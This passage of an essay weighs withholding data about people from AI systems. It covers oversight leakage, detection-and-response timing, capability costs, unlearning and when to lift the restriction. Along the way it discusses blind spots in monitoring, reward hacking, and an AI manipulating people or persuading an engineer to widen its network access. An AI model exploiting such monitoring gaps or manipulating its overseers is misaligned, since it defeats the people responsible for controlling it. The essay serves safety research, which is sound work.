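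In his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Rohin Shah first claimed that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, not on where its training feedback comes from. He thought an AI that does physics would learn little about people even if people trained it. Garrabrant replied that overseeing a system's reasoning brings in "the richness of being human" even when the task avoids it. Shah came to accept this for systems that do something like physics. He said there seems to be no neat, human-independent rule for judging reasoning, so feedback on it will carry information about people that the AI will pick up. He guessed that this feedback would increase the human information tenfold for a physics system, though he said he had made up the number. For sales or marketing, he thought it would add something like 1%.

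Both guesses could be true even if the feedback adds the same amount of information in both cases. If a physics task carries one unit of information about people and the feedback adds nine, the total becomes ten times as large. If a marketing task carries 900 units, the same nine add only 1%. Feedback on reasoning therefore weakens withholding most on tasks that carry little information about people, which are the tasks where withholding is most likely to work.

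The form of the feedback also affects how much human data the system receives. Ten thousand yes-or-no ratings carry at most 10,000 bits, or little more than a kilobyte. If reviewers add a 50-word comment to each rating, the system also receives half a million words about what people think of its reasoning, which is nearly the length of seven novels.

Shah conceded that human oversight leaks information about people to the system, but thought it was probably worth more than keeping the system ignorant. Without feedback on its reasoning, a system may develop the alien ways of thinking that Garrabrant had raised as a risk. Garrabrant said this was maybe obviously the larger risk, but he wasn't sure. Shah expected good oversight to keep a system from manipulating people even though it had learned about them. Taking feasibility into account, Shah rated the plan with human oversight more than a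 hundred times better. This was an offhand judgement about reaching a good future, not about how safe each system would be.

Shah described the oversight path as one that could halve the risk. If a developer had to choose between oversight and withholding, withholding would be the better choice only if it cut the risk by more than half. No experiment has measured either effect for knowledge of people. Garrabrant wanted researchers to explore several plans, so he did not need withholding to reduce the risk more than oversight would.

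Developers who withhold human data may still be able to keep some oversight. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that results from oversight research may carry over if a purely algorithmic source replaces the human feedback. In formal mathematics, a proof checker already verifies every step without any data about people. It can confirm that a step is valid but can't detect whether the step is part of a plan to do something else, so it replaces only part of what a human overseer does.

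Overseers can also read the system's reasoning without training the system on their opinion of it. Information then flows from the system to the people, and very little flows back. The overseers could still shut the system down if they saw something alarming. But if they keep adjusting the training until nothing looks alarming, each adjustment gives the system some information, just as it does when developers debug the transit designer. This arrangement is therefore useful mainly to a developer who is prepared to abandon a system instead of repairing it.

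Several other safeguards need no human feedback. Kumar and Garrabrant mention designs that let people safely interrupt a system, penalties for side effects, formal specifications, and containment. Containment suits withholding especially well, because a barrier between the system and the outside world also keeps out data about people. But the two can also fail together, since a single careless network connection would break both.

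### How long protection has to last

By the guards' standard described earlier, a barrier has to hold until someone can respond, so its strength is measured in time. According to the DoD Lock Program's *GSA Approved Security Vault Doors*, the US government's approved doors are rated to resist forced entry for 10 man-minutes, covert entry for 30 man-minutes, and surreptitious entry, which leaves no trace, for 20 man-hours. How long withholding human data offers protection also depends on how it fails. A careless upload might end the protection in days, while inference from laboratory logs might take years. A cautious developer would plan around the shortest of these times.

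Official rules also combine delay with other safeguards. The eCFR's *§ 2001.43 Storage* requires an additional control for an approved container holding Top Secret documents, such as an inspection every two hours or an alarm that brings someone within 15 minutes. The alarm response limit is five minutes for an open storage area without other layers of security around it.

The security consultant Winn Schwartau applied the same thinking to computer networks. He recalls in Times Higher Education that he and a colleague worked out the idea on bar napkins in Warsaw while waiting for their hosts. Schwartau gives the rule as

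P > D + R

where P is how long the protection lasts, D is how long it takes to detect an attack, and R is how long it takes to react. For an AI system without human data, P is the time from the first detectable sign that it is learning about people to the point where its human model is good enough to do harm with. D is at most the interval between checks, assuming that every check works. R is the time the developers need to confirm the finding and either make the system safe or switch it off.

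Suppose a system could develop a harmful human model in 90 days, and developers need two weeks to respond after a check detects the problem. With monthly checks, they finish responding within 30 + 14 = 44 days, at least 46 days before the system could have such a model. With quarterly checks, they may need 91 + 14 = 105 days, so the system could have a harmful human model for 15 days before they finish.

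In practice nobody would know that P was 90 days. Suppose instead that 90 days is the median, and that the protection has the same chance of ending on each day that it is still in place. The chance that it ends before the developers have responded is then 1 − 2^(−(D + R)/90).

| Checks | Response time | Longest D + R | Chance that protection ends first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 14 days | 105 days | 55% |
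| Monthly | 14 days | 44 days | 29% |
| Weekly | 14 days | 21 days | 15% |
| Daily | 14 days | 15 days | 11% |
| Weekly | 2 days | 9 days | 7% |

The monthly schedule that seemed to leave plenty of time now fails more than a quarter of the time in the worst case, when learning begins just after a check. Checking more often helps a lot at first, but once checks are weekly, the slow response accounts for most of the delay. Daily checks with a two-week response are worse than weekly checks with a two-day response.

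The rule also depends on detecting a human model before it becomes dangerous. If the checks can't detect anything until day 60 of the 90, only 30 days remain, which is enough for weekly checks but not monthly ones. If the checks can detect a human model only once it is good enough to do harm, no schedule satisfies the rule.

Checks can also miss things, and repeated checks can miss them for the same reason, which is again the problem of shared causes. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of missing a developing human model. With P at 90 days and a two-week response, monthly checks on days 30 and 60 both come early enough to be useful. If their misses are independent, both fail 9% of the time. If half of the misses come from a blind spot in the method, both fail about 17% of the time. Weekly checks would provide ten useful chances, but all ten would still fail 15% of the time because they share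 the blind spot. Alternating between two different methods would help more than using one method twice as often.

Schwartau doubts that anyone can measure P, the time protection lasts, for a computer network, so he sets it to zero. He then asks how much damage an intruder could do during D + R, the time needed for detection and reaction, which he calls exposure. In his example of a network with a fast alarm, detection takes ten seconds and reaction takes nine minutes, most of which people spend receiving the message and getting to a place where they can act. A developer who has no confidence in any estimate of P could do the same. With monthly checks and a two-week response, the developer would ask what the system could do to people in 44 days if it understood them from the start. The other safeguards would have to keep that harm tolerable, and any protection from withholding would be extra.

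Schwartau considers reaction the most critical and most neglected part of security. He has seen companies almost stop working during an attack because nobody had agreed what to do, and he recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each finding. A laboratory could decide before launch what evidence of a human model is enough to suspend the system, who can give the order, and how work will continue without it. Dung and Mai suggest keeping alternative alignment methods in reserve for when conditions change. A tested replacement would make it easier for a laboratory to act on an ambiguous warning, because switching off the restricted system would disrupt its work less.

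## What an AI loses by not knowing about people

A system that knows little about people is less useful, but estimates of how much less vary widely. Shah expected a large loss of performance, while the expected loss in the 2023 proposal to remove alignment research from training data was close to zero. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much text would be withheld.

### Finding work for the system

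In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is not obvious how to put a system without a human model to good use. A system that learns from what people say and choose also picks up information about what would be helpful. Without that information, the system needs a task that somebody has already stated in terms that don't depend on people. Kumar and Garrabrant see no obvious route to a better future even from complete success at theorem proving or at manufacturing objects with atomic precision, because a superintelligent tool that takes no account of its users' values may not bring about what they value.

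Stating the task is also difficult, because people leave out things they care about. If developers asked the transit designer for the shortest average journey, it might close every stop that few passengers use, because nobody had specified that a village should keep its bus. Researchers often respond by giving vaguer instructions and letting the machine work out what people meant. Kumar and Garrabrant find it hard to see how a machine could do that without modelling humans, so people would have to do most of the work of turning their wishes into exact specifications.

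Copying people may be the best way to do some jobs. A system that learned from experienced doctors which question to ask a patient next would also learn what doctors worry about, and the two might be impossible to separate.

### Shah's argument from information

Shah made a stronger version of this case in a reply to Kumar and Garrabrant. An AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and people want very few of them. Each bit of information about what they want halves the possibilities. If N behaviours are possible and G of them are acceptable, the number of bits needed to reach an acceptable one is

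b = log₂(N / G)

Shah expects the most useful systems to be those that get the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly. But a system with that much information understands people very well, even if nobody set out to give it a human model. Withholding that information limits how well the system can perform. Shah compares Siri, Apple's voice assistant, with the far more perceptive assistant in the film *Her*.

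In an invented case, a bank's system has to choose among a million possible letters to a customer whose husband has just died. Fifty of the letters are suitable, so the system needs log₂ 20,000, or about 14.3, bits of information to find one. The developers can supply some of this as rules, such as a word limit and a requirement to include the account number. If four rules each halve the options without excluding a suitable letter, the system still lacks about 10.3 bits, and only one in 1,250 of the remaining letters is suitable. The missing information is about tact. The bank could supply it by having staff accept or reject sample letters, but every verdict would be human data.

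An AI also has to interpret correctly the bits it gets about what people want. An instruction to prefer plans with little impact on the world contains only a few of those bits. Shah worried that a system might treat such an instruction as a complete description of what people want and never do anything.

The argument is weaker where most of the missing information isn't about people. Predicting how a protein folds takes a lot of information, but nearly all of it is about chemistry, and people supply little more than the request. Shah thought tools with formal specifications might be an exception, though he still expected their usefulness to have an upper limit. A developer therefore loses less by withholding human data when something other than human judgement can supply the missing information.

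### Tasks with a checkable answer

In Go, the rules determine who wins, so a short program can score any number of games and a learner can improve from the results. AlphaGo learned by studying human games. Its successor AlphaZero practised against itself and, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), discovered strategies over millions of games that had taken people millennia to develop. According to Communications of the ACM, the later versions needed no human data or prior knowledge except the rules, and eventually one version did not need the rules either. AlphaZero also became the stronger player, so the absence of human data did not limit its strength at Go.

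Protein structure is also checkable, because laboratories can measure it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction program, learned from measured structures and protein sequences. Shah cited it in 2021 as proof that AI can do some science without modelling people. He would still have bet against training an AI to reason well about science in general without learning from people, because learning from human reasoning seemed much easier than a long search.

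In formal mathematics, being able to check an answer doesn't settle how best to find it. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was among the most famous open problems in mathematics until November 2026. Linford (2026) reports in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof with Claude, dozens of volunteers compiled its 17 million lines, and the community certified it within a day. The checking software needed no knowledge of people, but Claude is a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. No system trained only on formal proofs found the same result, although one might have.

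### Tasks without one

In law, teaching and management, no short program can check whether a system has done well. A court may ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and a system can't answer that without some idea of what people foresee. The statutes and judgments it would need to read are also human data.

Suppose a pupil adds a half and a third and gets two fifths. A program that can only do arithmetic can mark the answer wrong and print the right one. A tutor with a human model can also work out that the pupil added the numerators and then the denominators, and explain why that doesn't work. This takes knowledge of how people go wrong. The same kind of knowledge did the most harm in Gorman and Armstrong's simulated recommender, so a developer can't remove the danger in this case and keep the teaching skill.

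A restricted system could handle parts of these jobs. A program can check that a hospital rota covers every shift and respects the legal limits on working hours, but it can't tell whether two nurses who have fallen out should share a night shift. A manager could let the system propose rotas and then choose among them. Developers would similarly have to turn other human problems into technical ones for the system. It would save some labour, but far less than a system that could do the whole job.

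### The case that the cost is close to zero

*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* starts from the same trade-off: an AI that knows nothing is very safe but useless. The author still thinks developers could make large gains in safety "at almost no general capability cost", because they have so far removed very little data for safety reasons.

The post considers two reasons why this might be wrong. First, machine-learning papers might be unusually valuable training text, because there is some evidence that training on computer code improves reasoning in general. The author would be surprised if removing the alignment forums did much damage, since they hold so little text, and would accept some loss. If the loss were too great, developers might have existing models write plausible but subtly wrong alignment research as a substitute, which could also mislead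 a misaligned model. Second, developers are running short of good text. The author replies that developers already discard high-quality material for legal reasons, such as copyright.

Both answers are reasonable for a tiny fraction of the corpus, but they don't extend to human data as a whole. Suppose the part of a model's error caused by limited data falls as D^(−0.28), where D is the amount of training text and the exponent is only illustrative. Removing 0.1% of the text raises that part of the error by 0.03%, removing half raises it by 21%, and removing 99% makes it 3.6 times as large. This calculation treats all text as interchangeable, so it leaves out the loss of anything the model could have learned only from the deleted text.

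Removing medicine did little harm to nearby subjects in the experiments described earlier, but almost every subject people write about involves human life. A history of steam engines, for example, includes ambition, patents and bad investments. The removal post's claim is only about a small first step away from current practice, and going much further could do more harm.

### What filtering costs when text is scarce

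How much filtering harms a model also depends on how much computing power the laboratory has. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared models trained on random samples of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with models trained on filtered versions of those samples. The models had between 15 million and 7 billion weights. For each dataset, the researchers looked for the best result that any amount of training could achieve.

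The main comparison used a sample of 670 million tokens and five standard filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. The filters removed things like repetitive or non-English pages. With little computing power, the raw pages gave the worst results. But once models had at least 330 million weights and had trained for long enough, often by going through the same text repeatedly, the raw pages gave better results than any of the five filtered sets. For the smallest model, there was no sign that the raw pages would overtake four of the five.

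Mohri and colleagues then added pages whose words they had scrambled into random order. These pages hurt small models but eventually helped larger ones. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", and a large enough model can use that.

Filtering still makes sense for current models. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their archive would start to beat training on data selected by a standard filter at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the computation used in the largest known pretraining runs, and ten times the amount projected for 2030 in one forecast they cite.

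These filters were meant to improve quality, not to remove a subject, so the experiments don't measure how much a model loses without human data. They do suggest that the loss will grow. If even scrambled pages become useful as computing power grows, a laboratory that deletes well-written pages about people will fall further behind its rivals. The scrambled pages also suggest that a strong model could learn about people from fragments that a poor filter missed.

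But the result may matter less for a system with a narrow purpose. Mohri and colleagues mainly scored their models on predicting web pages, educational texts and synthetic documents. A developer who withholds human data wants a model that is bad at predicting what people write, and would care only whether its proofs or circuit designs had got worse. A system that can generate its own practice problems also doesn't run out of training material the way a model trained on web pages does.

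### Capability without human data

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model on problems it made up itself. The model acts as both proposer, writing small programming puzzles, and solver, trying to answer them. Depending on the puzzle, the solver must predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The computer runs the code to check each answer, so no person has to mark it.

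The proposer's reward keeps the puzzles at a useful level of difficulty. If s is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, then

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A puzzle that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. A puzzle that it always or never solves earns nothing, because the solver would learn nothing from it.

The resulting system did better on average in coding and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-made examples. But "zero data" describes only this stage of training, because Zhao and colleagues started from pretrained language models. Larger starting models improved more, with gains of 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. This pattern fits the idea that self-play sharpens abilities that came from human text, though larger models may also learn more from any training. The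 method does nothing to remove a model of people that the system already has. One version, built on Meta's Llama 3.1, occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning enough to call for work on safety.

AlphaProof is a similar case, since it combined AlphaZero's method with a pretrained language model.

A few systems begin without human text. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot, a 2026 program with no neural network. It searches for the simplest program that explains a set of examples. On the public version of ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, it scored 13.33% at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. A separate version rediscovered equations from physics, biology and business in noisy measurements. AlexNot still learned something from people indirectly, because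 its makers gave it pattern-matchers based on what they call core knowledge. They don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI, and they got a better score by combining their program with a neural network.

The most ambitious attempt is at Silver's start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe his planned "superlearner" as having "No pre-training. No imitation." It is supposed to discover everything from basic movement to new science by acting in an environment built for it to learn from. Huang and Lin are investors describing a hope, but Kahn reports that the funding round valued the company at $5 billion. Kahn also reports that three of its new co-founders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top human players at the strategy game StarCraft II.

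| System | Did it start from a model trained on human text? | Other human input |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | No | The rules of the games |
| AlphaFold | No | Laboratory measurements of proteins |
| AlexNot | No | Pattern-matchers supplied by its makers |
| AlphaProof | Yes | About 100,000 formal proofs |
| Absolute Zero | Yes | The design of the puzzle types |
| Claude, on the Riemann hypothesis | Yes | A mathematician working with it |
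| Ineffable's superlearner (planned) | No | The design of the world it learns in |

The finished systems that started without human text are excellent, or at least efficient, at particular kinds of problem, while those that can handle almost any kind started with human text. So the evidence supports Shah's 2021 position fairly well. AI can do some science without knowing about people, but nobody has yet built a general scientific reasoner that way. This will change if Silver succeeds.

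Even then, a superlearner might not remain ignorant of people. Richard Sutton, who wrote with Silver about learning from experience, now has his own company with the same general aim. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from its own experience. If they are right, a developer who seals a system inside a generated world to keep it away from people will also limit what it can learn about everything else. But an agent that learns in the real world will meet people. *The Shape of the Ask*, an essay on Silver's programme, presents other minds as "a small difficulty" for learning from experience, and that difficulty would help a developer trying to withhold human data.

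### The cost to safety research

Some of the lost usefulness would be in safety work. Hubinger's point that a STEM AI can't help with alignment research applies to any system that can't think about people. The removal post would let developers add alignment research back to models they had found safe, and notes that a specialised research assistant would probably need some such extra training anyway. A developer who has withheld all human data can't do this so easily, because adding that research back would end the protection.

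Even the narrow proposal has critics who have tested something similar. *Alignment Pretraining* showed that examples of well-behaved AI made models behave better, and the team found adding good examples much more effective than removing bad ones. They said they did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. One of them expected that a model trained without material on misalignment would reason much less well about AI, which would make it worse at automating alignment research and at advising governments and the public about the risks.

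A commenter on that work raised a subtler problem, with the example of reward hacking, which means earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. A model that has never read about reward hacking may be less likely to try it. But training is imperfect, and sooner or later the model may stumble on a cheat and get rewarded for it. Without context, it may draw the wrong lesson about what its developers want and be less able to correct itself. The commenter was reasoning from earlier results and hadn't tested this directly. Still, the concern applies even more to a system that has no human data, because nearly everything it could use to judge whether its developers regard an action as cheating is information about people.

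Withholding also rules out some research directions or makes them less relevant. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that several leading approaches to alignment rely on human modelling by design, including debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. Penalties for side effects would be less relevant because they make most sense for a system that acts directly in the real world, and such a system probably needs a human model. Safety researchers would have to develop other methods, and in 2019 almost nobody was doing practical engineering work on such methods.

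### Byrnes's challenge

A laboratory might accept all these losses and still fail to make anyone safer. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that no one, including Hubinger and Garrabrant, had offered a plausible plan for using a STEM AI to deal with the main problem, that someone else will build an unrestricted AI the next year. Another commenter replied that even selfish developers would adopt a well-designed sandbox because it reduces performance little or not at all. The response was that this holds only until someone wants to use the AI to improve medicine.

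Shah had reached a similar conclusion from his argument about bits. If restricted systems perform worse, then restricting them helps only when developers can tolerate falling behind. He could think of two such situations. In one, governments and companies around the world agree not to build the dangerous kind of AI. In the other, a single developer gets so far ahead that its AI can help it stop everyone else. But the AI would have to help without considering how society would react to its actions, so the developers would need to make the plan themselves and use the AI only for some powerful technology that the plan required. Shah thought this was particularly unlikely to work, though he called that an intuition.

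In 2021, Byrnes told Garrabrant and Shah that an AI that couldn't interact with people seemed uncompetitive and unable to solve all of alignment, and he asked for a plausible story in which it helped. Garrabrant suggested using such an AI to invent brain scanning, an idea that Byrnes found helpful but not fully convincing. Garrabrant also thought that developers might turn some engineering problems, such as how to build a quantum computer, into mathematical questions that a system could practise on as AlphaZero practised Go. He said he didn't know how to get from there to reliable brain scanning.

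The rest of Garrabrant's argument was a thought experiment. He imagined a world where physics gave people unlimited computing power if they solved one hard mathematical puzzle. A system that knew nothing about people could solve the puzzle, and its developers could then use the computing power to run a safer method that had previously required too much of it. Garrabrant said our world isn't like that, but he argued that whether a purely technical breakthrough could be enough depends on what technology makes possible, and that nothing about the nature of intelligence rules it out. He thought systems without human models had a small but not negligible chance of saving the world, and that this was enough to justify research.

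One participant in the discussion suggested that someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 would have gained enormous influence from technical knowledge alone. Shah doubted that this would work for anyone who wasn't already a great power. Another participant pointed out that a developer who gained such influence would still have to make AI safe afterwards, which was the hard part.

Byrnes's challenge has become more pressing since then, because several companies now sell general-purpose systems trained on human text, and a restricted system can't protect the public from those. A restricted system can lower the risk from the laboratory that runs it and give that laboratory's customers designs or proofs that are easier to trust. These benefits are much smaller than what Garrabrant hoped for, but a developer can get them without a plan for saving the world.

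## When the restriction should be lifted

A laboratory that withholds human data loses some usefulness every year, and the protection this provides will probably shrink. At some point the protection no longer justifies the loss. Nobody has measured either the loss or the protection for knowledge of people, so any worked example has to use invented numbers, but it can still show which assumptions matter most.

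### A stopping rule

Developers should keep withholding human data for as long as the harm this averts each year exceeds the usefulness it costs each year. Let h₁ be the system's hazard rate with a human model and h₀ its hazard rate under the restriction. The averted hazard is the difference, a = h₁ − h₀. If V is the size of the harm and c is the yearly cost in the same units, developers should stop when

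a(t) × V = c

In the earlier example, the hazard rate was 4% a year with a human model and 1% without one, so a starts at 3%. Suppose it then fades as e^(−t/2), where t is in years. The 2 in this expression is called the time constant, and it means that the averted hazard halves about every 1.4 years. If the harm is worth 100 units and the restriction costs 1 unit a year, then

3e^(−t/2) = 1, so t = 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.2 years

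By that time the restriction has averted 4 units of expected harm and its downsides total 2.2, for a net gain of 1.8. Lifting it a year early would reduce the gain to 1.5, and a year late to 1.6, so developers don't need to lift it on the exact date. But if they forgot about the restriction for more than about 5.6 years, its downsides would outweigh the harm it averted.

With a₀ for the averted hazard at the start and τ for the time constant, the general formula is

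t = τ ln(a₀V / c)

| Change to the example | When to stop |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 years |
| The cost grows as e^(0.4t), or about 49% a year | 1.2 years |
| The harm is twice as bad | 3.6 years |
| The harm is ten times as bad | 6.8 years |
| The protection fades twice as fast | 1.1 years |
| The protection fades half as fast | 4.4 years |
| The restriction costs 3 units a year or more | Never start |

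The best length for the restriction is proportional to the time constant but depends only on the logarithm of the stakes. If nothing else changes, doubling the stakes adds 1.4 years, the time the protection takes to halve. Developers choosing a date would often learn more from measuring how fast the protection fades than from better estimating how bad a catastrophe would be.

Much of this follows from the assumption that protection fades exponentially. A sealed program that learns only from formal proofs might never learn about people. In that case, the averted hazard would stay at 3%, and there would be no reason to lift the restriction while its cost remained below 3 units a year.

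If the danger arises once rather than building up over time, developers should wait as long as the amount by which better safeguards reduce the risk each year, multiplied by the harm V, exceeds the yearly cost c. The next table starts with a one-off risk of 15%, keeps the harm at 100 units and the cost at 1 unit a year, and assumes the restriction holds throughout.

| Share of the remaining danger that better safeguards remove each year | Best time to lift the restriction |
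|---|---|
| 5% | Immediately |
| 26% | 5.0 years |
| 63% | 2.7 years |
| 95% | 1.3 years |

Bostrom found the same pattern in his model of when to launch superintelligence, where the downside of waiting is that people die of ordinary causes. The waits are longest when safety progress is moderately fast, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary.

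Bostrom also compares fixed dates with plans that respond to safety tests. In his model, a system with a catastrophe risk of r fails each test with probability r. A system with an 80% risk would pass three independent tests in a row less than 1% of the time, one with a 20% risk 51% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time. The tests would therefore identify the most dangerous system but could hardly distinguish the other two. Even crude tests improve the outcome, because developers can launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures. Developers of a restricted system could likewise use the calculated date as a deadline for a review, and decide beforehand which test results would justify adding the withheld data.

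### Adding data is easier than removing it

Developers who wait too long can still add human data later, but those who add it too soon may be unable to remove what the model learned from it. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), unlearning methods that guarantee complete removal are computationally infeasible for large language models. The practical methods are approximate, and it is hard to check whether they have deleted knowledge or only suppressed the behaviour that reveals it.

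Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that unlearning mostly suppressed the material instead of deleting it. They used six methods to make a model with 6 billion weights forget a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. The harshest setting cut the model's accuracy on that material from 78.9% to 58.2%. One pass of fine-tuning on the same material then brought accuracy back to about 77% for two of the methods.

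Some recovery was to be expected, since the fine-tuning supplied the missing text. But Xu and colleagues found that unrelated text also revived the knowledge, though more slowly. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes similar results from other teams. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the filtered models learned no biology from unrelated encyclopaedia articles, presumably because they had no suppressed knowledge to revive.

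Permanently removing knowledge while leaving everything else intact proved exceptionally hard, and Xu and colleagues report only one case that seemed to achieve it. Knowledge of people would probably be even harder to remove.

The order of training also affects how quickly data can be removed. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in different orders. They then tried to remove the dataset that had taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. Removal was almost always slowest when the models had learned the refusals last. If the same is true of human data, a developer who added it at the end and immediately wanted to remove it would be trying when removal is slowest. Refusing requests is a narrow habit, though, so the result might not hold for knowledge of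 people.

Developers who control the system can save a copy of its weights before adding human data and return to that copy if something goes wrong. This is simpler than unlearning because the saved copy was never trained on that data. But going back to it can't reverse what the newer version has already done, such as persuading an engineer to give it access to another network, and it does nothing about a stolen copy of the newer version.

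The more these irreversible effects matter, the more cautious developers should be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that adding the data leads to the 100-unit harm, and that a year of testing would reveal half of the bad cases. Adding the data now means 10 units of expected harm. Waiting a year loses 1 unit of usefulness and leaves 5 units of expected harm, for a total of 6, plus the loss from any further delay after a failed test. If developers could instead always catch the problem and restore the saved copy after only 5 units of harm, adding the data at once would mean 0.5 units of expected harm, less than the 1 unit lost by waiting.

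Researchers have also tried to make learning reversible. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add separate modules to a network during pretraining and direct knowledge of sensitive subjects, such as virology and cybersecurity, into them. Switching off a module leaves a model that behaves much like one trained on filtered data. The method worked in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

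*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that confined biology to designated weights in a model trained on Wikipedia. Even unlabelled biology text changed mostly those weights, so labelling errors did less harm than they did with filtering. A developer might use a similar method to add human data in a removable form. But nobody has shown that this works for a subject as widespread as human behaviour, and an intruder or a careless employee could switch the disabled weights back on.

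### Two reasons to stop

The averted hazard can shrink for two reasons, which call for very different responses. Other safeguards may have become good enough to control a system that understands people, which lowers h₁, or the restricted system may have already learned what people are like, which raises h₀.

| Situation | Hazard rate with a human model (h₁) | Hazard rate under the restriction (h₀) | Averted hazard | Sensible response |
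|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4% | 1% | 3% | Keep withholding |
| Other safeguards have improved | 1.5% | 1% | 0.5% | Return the data in stages |
| The protection has mostly gone | 4% | 3.5% | 0.5% | Suspend the system or strengthen its other safeguards |

In the last two rows, the restriction averts only half a unit of harm a year, while its drawbacks amount to a whole unit, so it is no longer worth keeping. But in the last row, the system is more than three times as dangerous as it was at the start. A developer who looked only at the stopping rule might add the human data and carry on as before.

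The opposite mistake is to keep a restriction for reassurance after it has stopped working. Reviewers will keep trusting plans that look sound when they no longer have reason to, and managers may put off buying better monitoring. Suppose the hazard rate has risen to 4%, and monitoring would cut it to 2%, but nobody buys it because they think the restriction is enough. The false reassurance then adds 2 units of expected harm a year, on top of the unit of lost usefulness. Bostrom warns of a similar problem with a badly designed pause on AI, in which box-ticking crowds out work on the real risks.

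Developers could reduce this danger by deciding separately whether to rely on the restriction and whether to keep enforcing it. For instance, they might stop counting it as a safeguard whenever six months passed without new tests showing that it still worked. They would keep filtering the data even then, since more human data could improve a model of humans that was already dangerous. If somebody forgot to run the tests, the laboratory would become more cautious and the system would learn nothing extra.

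### Building defences during the delay

Lifting the restriction for the better reason requires developers to use the delay well. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* makes a parallel argument about terrorists and hackers. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Keeping a dangerous ability away from everyone would therefore require increasingly invasive controls that would become less effective over time.

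Toner calls the period before a dangerous ability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to use it to build defences. Her tentative examples include helping operators of power grids and other infrastructure improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She suggests lengthening the buffer by slowing the spread of the ability or by forecasting it earlier so that defenders can start sooner.

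Withholding human data resembles the first of these. Developers of a restricted system can also do the second, because ordinary chatbots already understand people well enough to show what manipulation by an AI looks like. Developers can use these chatbots to train reviewers and test monitoring tools long before the restricted system gets any human data. This partly answers the worry that safety work on a system ignorant of people won't carry over to one that understands them, but a system that had learned to reason without human examples might still manipulate people in ways that no chatbot would.

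Toner explicitly excludes AI takeover from the risks her argument covers. People have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. She also accepts that very rapid progress could make the buffer too short. So her case supports using a delay to prepare, but gives no reason to think two or three years would be enough.

### Returning the data in stages

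*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* describes how developers could return withheld data. They would first screen the model with whatever tools they had, then fine-tune it on the missing material, monitoring the fine-tuning very carefully.

This order has a weakness when the missing material is human data, because the system is screened before it has a model of humans and may pass only because it doesn't yet know how to deceive anyone. Developers would have to test it again after every addition. The additions should also be small, at least for a model that already reads English, because a small amount of medical text was enough to undo the effect of filtering.

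It would make sense to release data about what people want before data about their mistakes, since knowledge of irrationalities did the most harm at first in Gorman and Armstrong's simulation. Real data usually mixes the two, but some sources are safer than others.

| Stage | Data added | What to check before going further |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written standards, such as the longest acceptable walk to a stop | Whether designs improve without any sign that the system is modelling its reviewers |
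| 2 | Passenger counts and travel surveys | Whether it predicts only crowds or also individuals |
| 3 | Complaints and records of public meetings | Whether its plans have become more persuasive without becoming better |
| Never | Its own reviewers' comments and the test protocols | Whether any of this has leaked |

Developers could compare the system with a copy saved before each stage to see what the new data had changed. A commenter on the 2023 proposal suggested a benchmark for how much a model knows about alignment, and the proposal's author welcomed the idea. A similar benchmark for how much the system knows about people would show whether a stage had taught it more than its developers intended.

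Bostrom's model is a reason to keep the system sealed off for a while after it receives human data. He expects safety research to advance unusually fast for perhaps weeks or months once researchers can study the system they need to control, and then fairly fast for about a year. A restricted system with newly added human data would offer a similar opportunity. A few months of study then might be more useful than waiting the same few months before adding the data.

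There is a little experimental evidence on when to introduce risky material during training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Some models were trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training. The researchers then added harmful material that they had rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of refusing harmful requests. One group was trained with this material from the start, and another was trained only on safe text throughout.

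When generating text in the usual way, models that started training on the rewritten material 20% or 60% of the way through were the safest immediately after pretraining, and models trained only on safe text were the least safe. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, starting at about 20% worked best. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety lessons more deeply once it has a general grasp of language, though they didn't test this explanation.

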